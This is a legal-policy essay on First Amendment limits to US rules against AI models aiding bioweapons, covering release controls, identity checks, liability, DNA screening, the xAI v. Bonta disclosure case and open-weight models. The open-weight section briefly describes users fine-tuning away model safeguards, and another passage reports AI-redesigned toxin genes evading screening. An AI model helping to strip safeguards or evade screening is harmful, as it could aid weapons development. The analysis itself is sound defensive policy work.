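DW reported that the Commerce Department also lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials had finished the voluntary framework the executive order called for by early August but refused to publish it. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term.

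Lee (2026) had reached the conclusion in his title, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, by the end of June. Adam Conner develops the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step created a licensing system, but a company that watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. He worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, or secretly demand changes to what a model says. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

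### Would release controls survive a First Amendment challenge?

The government could not defend these controls just by calling them voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. It also reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint, although the commission had no power to ban a book. A developer could argue that a request made two weeks after the order against Anthropic was also a prior restraint.

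The developer would still have to show that releasing a model, or letting people use it, is speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed Bernstein's encryption lawsuit, thinks models raise the same concerns as encryption software. EFF considers export controls especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. It also suspects that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to supply models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A retaliation claim would avoid the question of whether weights are speech, because it could rest on the company's public statements, which plainly are speech. But Anthropic would need to prove that the government meant to punish it, and the company called the June order a misunderstanding.

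Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing model weights, even though it is still unclear whether weights are speech. This seems right, because leaving the protections out is the riskier choice. If Congress omits them and a court later decides that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole system, whereas including them unnecessarily would lose the government little beyond some speed and secrecy.

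The government would have to change a lot to meet the *Freedman* safeguards. The June order came without a public standard or a prompt hearing, and the classified tests make it hard for a developer to know what its model must not do. Congress could publish the standard and let a judge review the secret evidence in private. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Better procedure could well be enough to make a refusal constitutional if it is based on a test of whether the model helps people make weapons, but not if it is based on the model's political opinions.

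A test of that kind has an advantage over the sample statute because it measures what a model can do, regardless of how the model learned to do it. A model that worked out a listed finding from raw sequences would comply with the sample statute but fail the test. The vaccine laboratory could train on any paper it wanted and would face restrictions only on release.

But the 2026 system does not provide such a test for biology. The benchmarks in Executive Order 14409 concern hacking, so a model could help design a virus and still not count as a covered frontier model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) also points out that developers may refuse to take part, or the review may be too short to find a problem. A rule on release also does little about theft or employee misuse of a model before its launch.

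### Checks on who uses a model

A developer can also offer a model to everyone but reserve its most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and OpenAI has offered three levels of access to its models for security work, according to Claw Times. In biology, anyone might ask how vaccines work, but only a virologist with a verified employer could get detailed help changing how a virus spreads.

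A company that chooses to check people's identities before answering questions on certain subjects raises no First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains only the government. A statute requiring those checks would be open to objection because they would depend on the subject of a question and would make people identify themselves to get information. In *Lamont*, the Supreme Court would not let the Post Office make people ask for communist mail before delivering it. In *Denver Area v. FCC* (1996), it struck down a rule that made cable subscribers request sexually explicit channels in writing, partly because people would fear for their reputations if the list of subscribers who had asked leaked. A student who wants to understand the 2011 bird-flu experiments might have similar fears about a government-mandated register.

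The government would cite *Paxton*, which upheld age checks for sexual material, but the ruling helps only a little. Those checks were meant to keep out children, who have no right to that material, and no group of readers similarly lacks a right to read virology.

The law would be easier to defend if it covered only tools that do laboratory design work. Asking a biological model to design a new viral protein that no paper contains is less like reading and more like the work for which scientists already register with the government. A court would probably accept identity checks for such a model more readily than for a chatbot that explains a published article. With either kind of tool, the vaccine laboratory could pass the checks and use the whole model, so the law would burden research far less than the sample statute would.

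Identity checks are weakest against insiders. The users Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were working scientists, and some of them might have passed such a check. A developer would also have to monitor what approved customers do, which costs money and gives the company a record of their unpublished research.

### Criminal law, required safeguards and liability

Federal law already punishes the acts that the sample statute is meant to prevent. Under 18 U.S.C. 175, anyone who makes or keeps a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. That law applies to conduct, such as stockpiling anthrax, that the First Amendment does not protect.

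Congress passed another law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), in 1999 after years of worry about bomb-making instructions on the internet. It forbids teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient plans one. The maximum sentence is twenty years. In 2020 a judge sentenced Jarrett Smith, a soldier stationed in Kansas, to thirty months under this law for giving bomb-making instructions to an undercover FBI agent.

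Section 842(p) is defensible because it requires intent or knowledge. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A virologist who publishes in a journal has no such intent. The law therefore applies to the listed papers only when somebody passes one on to help with an attack.

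For the same reason, the law does little about chatbots. A developer seldom knows about any particular conversation, and a court is unlikely to decide that software intends a crime. A user who asks for instructions is not teaching anyone. Prosecutors could use section 842(p) against someone who tuned a model for terrorists and sold it to them, but could hardly use it against the maker of a general model that a terrorist misused. The threat of prison may also do little to deter someone willing to start a pandemic.

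Congress could go further and require developers to block dangerous assistance. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended such a duty in their Lawfare essay on California's vetoed safety bill. Since they generally don't regard a chatbot's answers as protected speech, their main constitutional worry is that a rule could be so burdensome that it makes the tool useless for expression. Paradis would disagree about the level of protection, but he maintains in a Lawfare article that AI systems can be regulated.

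If the First Amendment protects chatbot answers, the wording of the duty would matter a great deal. A rule that chatbots may not discuss viral transmission would restrict truthful information by subject, and after *Chiles* the government could not defend it just by calling it a rule on conduct. A rule against helping a user who has revealed a plan to attack people would be close to section 842(p). Most requests for dangerous information fall between these two cases, because a user with bad intentions can ask the same question as a vaccine designer. A duty to take reasonable precautions lets developers use judgment in these cases but leaves them unsure how much to block.

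Liability lawsuits raise a similar problem. The mushroom book in the Third Circuit's comparison comes from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on the book, an encyclopaedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. A court that thinks a chatbot is like an encyclopaedia would protect the chatbot's developer in the same way. If Congress instead made developers liable for any harm, however careful they were, developers would have an incentive to refuse every question about viruses, much as Los Angeles booksellers would have had an incentive to remove books from their shelves in *Smith v. California*.

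A negligence rule, under which the victim must prove that the company was careless, would reduce that incentive. It would also apply equally to models trained on textbooks and models trained on listed research. But it compensates people only after they are harmed, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A company that would be bankrupted by liability for a thousand deaths would pay no more for a million, so liability deters the worst outcomes less than it should.

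### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories buy it from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies voluntarily screen orders, comparing each one with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. In 2024 the White House required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Congress could require screening by every seller and by makers of machines that print DNA in a buyer's own laboratory.

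A rule requiring companies to screen DNA orders has the least First Amendment risk of the alternatives, because it restricts the sale of a physical material without limiting what people can read, write or train AI on. Artists and engineers have stored poems and pictures in DNA, but screening would stop such an order only if its sequence happened to match part of a virus. Officials would need published science to list the dangerous sequences, as they need published chemistry to regulate explosives.

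Screening also works whichever model an attacker has used, and even if they have used none. But a buyer can go to a foreign company that does not screen, or split an order among several sellers. Biological models can also help an attacker disguise a sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that software could redesign the genes for known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The companies improved their programs, but a few of the redesigned genes still got through. Screening also does not stop someone who already has a sample of a virus.

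### *xAI v. Bonta* and the disclosure of training data

California has taken the mildest approach, requiring developers to describe their training data without restricting it. The state enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Since January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must first post a summary of the training data on a website (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open-weight models. It sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

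The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve required topics. They include the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. A developer must also say whether it cleaned or modified the data and why. A company that filtered out virology papers would apparently have to mention it.

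xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and said its datasets are valuable because rivals can't see them. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, taking its property without payment, and doing so in terms too vague to follow. The company asked Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in central California, to block enforcement while the case went on. He refused on 4 March.

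A law that makes a company speak about set topics is content-based, so it would ordinarily face strict scrutiny. Bernal applied a milder test because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech. Although they don't propose a sale, Ninth Circuit precedent also treats required disclosures as commercial speech if they tell actual or potential customers about what they might buy. xAI objected that the state wanted to influence its models' opinions by exposing the data behind them. Bernal found no sign of this in the law. To judge how reliable a model was, he wrote, a customer might simply want to know whether its developer had used certain medical or scientific data.

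Bernal then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. The test from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, is easier for the government to meet. It allows reasonable requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts. Bernal was inclined to think the law would pass this test, but noted that the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside cases about misleading advertising. He therefore applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

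Under that test, Bernal believed that at least some customers would find the summaries useful. But he said later evidence might show that they were of little use or that California had demanded more than it needed, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

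xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 18 November. The company wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California describes the summaries as ordinary facts about a product. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force.

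The most difficult precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another suit by one of Elon Musk's companies against the same attorney general. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. It held that those reports were not commercial speech because they forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A dataset's size and collection date are much less controversial. If the court treats them like opinions about hate speech, disclosure rules will lose most of their legal advantage over stronger rules.

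Congress could adapt California's AB 2013 by requiring developers to say whether they trained on listed research. Bernal's example about scientific data would help defend this requirement. However, he declined to block AB 2013 partly because nothing suggested that California disapproved of any particular data, and an official list of dangerous papers would suggest that the government disapproves of those papers. Attackers could also use a public notice to choose which models to try first. Developers could instead report confidentially to an agency, but the government would then have to justify the rule by national security rather than customers' interests.

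Disclosure on this scale would at least produce evidence. The government's case for a training ban is weaker because nobody has compared large models trained with and without the listed papers, and an agency that knew what each developer had used could begin to make that comparison. AB 2013 itself is too general for this. OpenAI's summary, for example, groups its data into broad sources such as public material and partnerships, so it doesn't show whether a model was trained on any given paper. Even after full disclosure, a developer may still release a dangerous model.

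### Why open-weight models weaken these rules

*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) points out that many proposed rules assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what customers do with it. Anthropic could switch off Fable because the model ran on servers under its control. A company that publishes weights can't do this. People can run a model on their own computers without passing an identity check, and nobody else can update the safeguards on their saved copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but that export controls may still work if they apply at the right point.

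After Meta published its Llama models, other people released versions with the original safeguards removed, such as "badLlama", according to Lawfare. A legal duty to block dangerous assistance would bind Meta but have no effect on these altered versions.

Open models quickly followed closed ones in 2026. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that two Chinese companies released open models with comparable hacking abilities in the week when the government acted against Fable, though it concedes that these models had not yet been shown to equal Mythos. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, describes how another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came close to the leading systems on 16 July. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, both the American and Chinese governments have signalled that they want to rein in such models.

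US rules so far exempt open models and published software. The White House framework excludes open models and says it does not restrict them after release, Axios reported. Export regulations also exempt widely published software, partly to protect free access to information, according to the Harvard Law Review. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that this gap is effectively impossible to close, because nobody can control weights after publication and the First Amendment may prevent the government from stopping publication. The result is perverse for safety, because a developer can avoid review by publishing its model's weights, after which the model cannot be recalled.

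The best argument for acting on training data is that users can train a model to stop refusing requests, but they can't extract knowledge it never learned. Models trained on filtered data have resisted tampering better than models with added safeguards, and every copy of a filtered model has the same protection.

But the argument supports filtering more than it supports the sample statute. The listed papers remain in the journals, so a user who wants the knowledge a model lacks can fine-tune an open model on them. The statute forbids that if the model is large enough, but an agency would have trouble detecting the training on a private computer, and Chinese developers can ignore the ban. The argument better supports controls on new data, because the missing material would not already be published.

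Congress could get part of the same benefit by requiring tests before anyone publishes a powerful model's weights. A developer would have to show that its model gives little help with pandemic viruses even after someone has tried to fine-tune it for that purpose. Filtering the training data would be one way to pass. The developer would choose what to leave out, so officials would not need a list of disfavoured papers.

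Such a test would avoid much of the sample statute's problem with content but create a bigger problem with publication, because developers could not share a model until an official was satisfied. The sample statute lets them share any model they made lawfully. If weights are speech, requiring approval before release is a prior restraint. Rozenshtein would say that weights are mainly instructions for a machine, and the courts have not decided. Vagle's safeguards matter most here, since a long wait would be hardest on the researchers and small companies that publish weights.

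A court deciding whether the sample statute is necessary would compare it with all these alternatives. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld an order blocking a federal law against commercial websites that let children see sexual material, because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would work less well. Filters could also block foreign websites, which the law could not reach. A developer would make the same argument for DNA screening, which hinders someone using a Chinese model as much as someone using an American one. The government could reply that screening covers only one step in making a virus. But it would have to prove that the ban adds something that screening, identity checks and release tests together do not.

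| Rule | First Amendment risk | Reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban on training with listed papers | High if the First Amendment covers training | Every large model that American developers train | Fine-tuning at home, foreign models and the same findings in unlisted sources |
| Review before a closed model's release | Moderate with public standards and quick access to a court, high without them | Dangerous abilities from any source | Open models, and biology if the tests cover only hacking |
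| Tests before anyone publishes weights | Moderate to high, because it is unsettled whether weights are speech | American open models, including what users could add by fine-tuning | Foreign open models |
| Identity checks for sensitive biology | Low for design tools, moderate for chatbots | Strangers who want dangerous help | Insiders and downloaded models |
| Section 842(p) and weapons crimes | Low, because prosecutors must prove intent, knowledge or harmful conduct | People who make weapons or knowingly help to | Developers who don't know about the misuse, and attackers whom prison doesn't deter |
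| Duty to block weapons help, and liability for carelessness | Moderate, rising with the breadth of the duty | Answers based on any source | Copies from which users have removed the safeguards |
| DNA screening | Very low | Attackers using any model or none | Sellers who don't screen, disguised sequences and existing virus samples |
| Disclosure of training data | Low to moderate, depending on the Ninth Circuit | Any developer offering a model to the public | Prevents nothing by itself |
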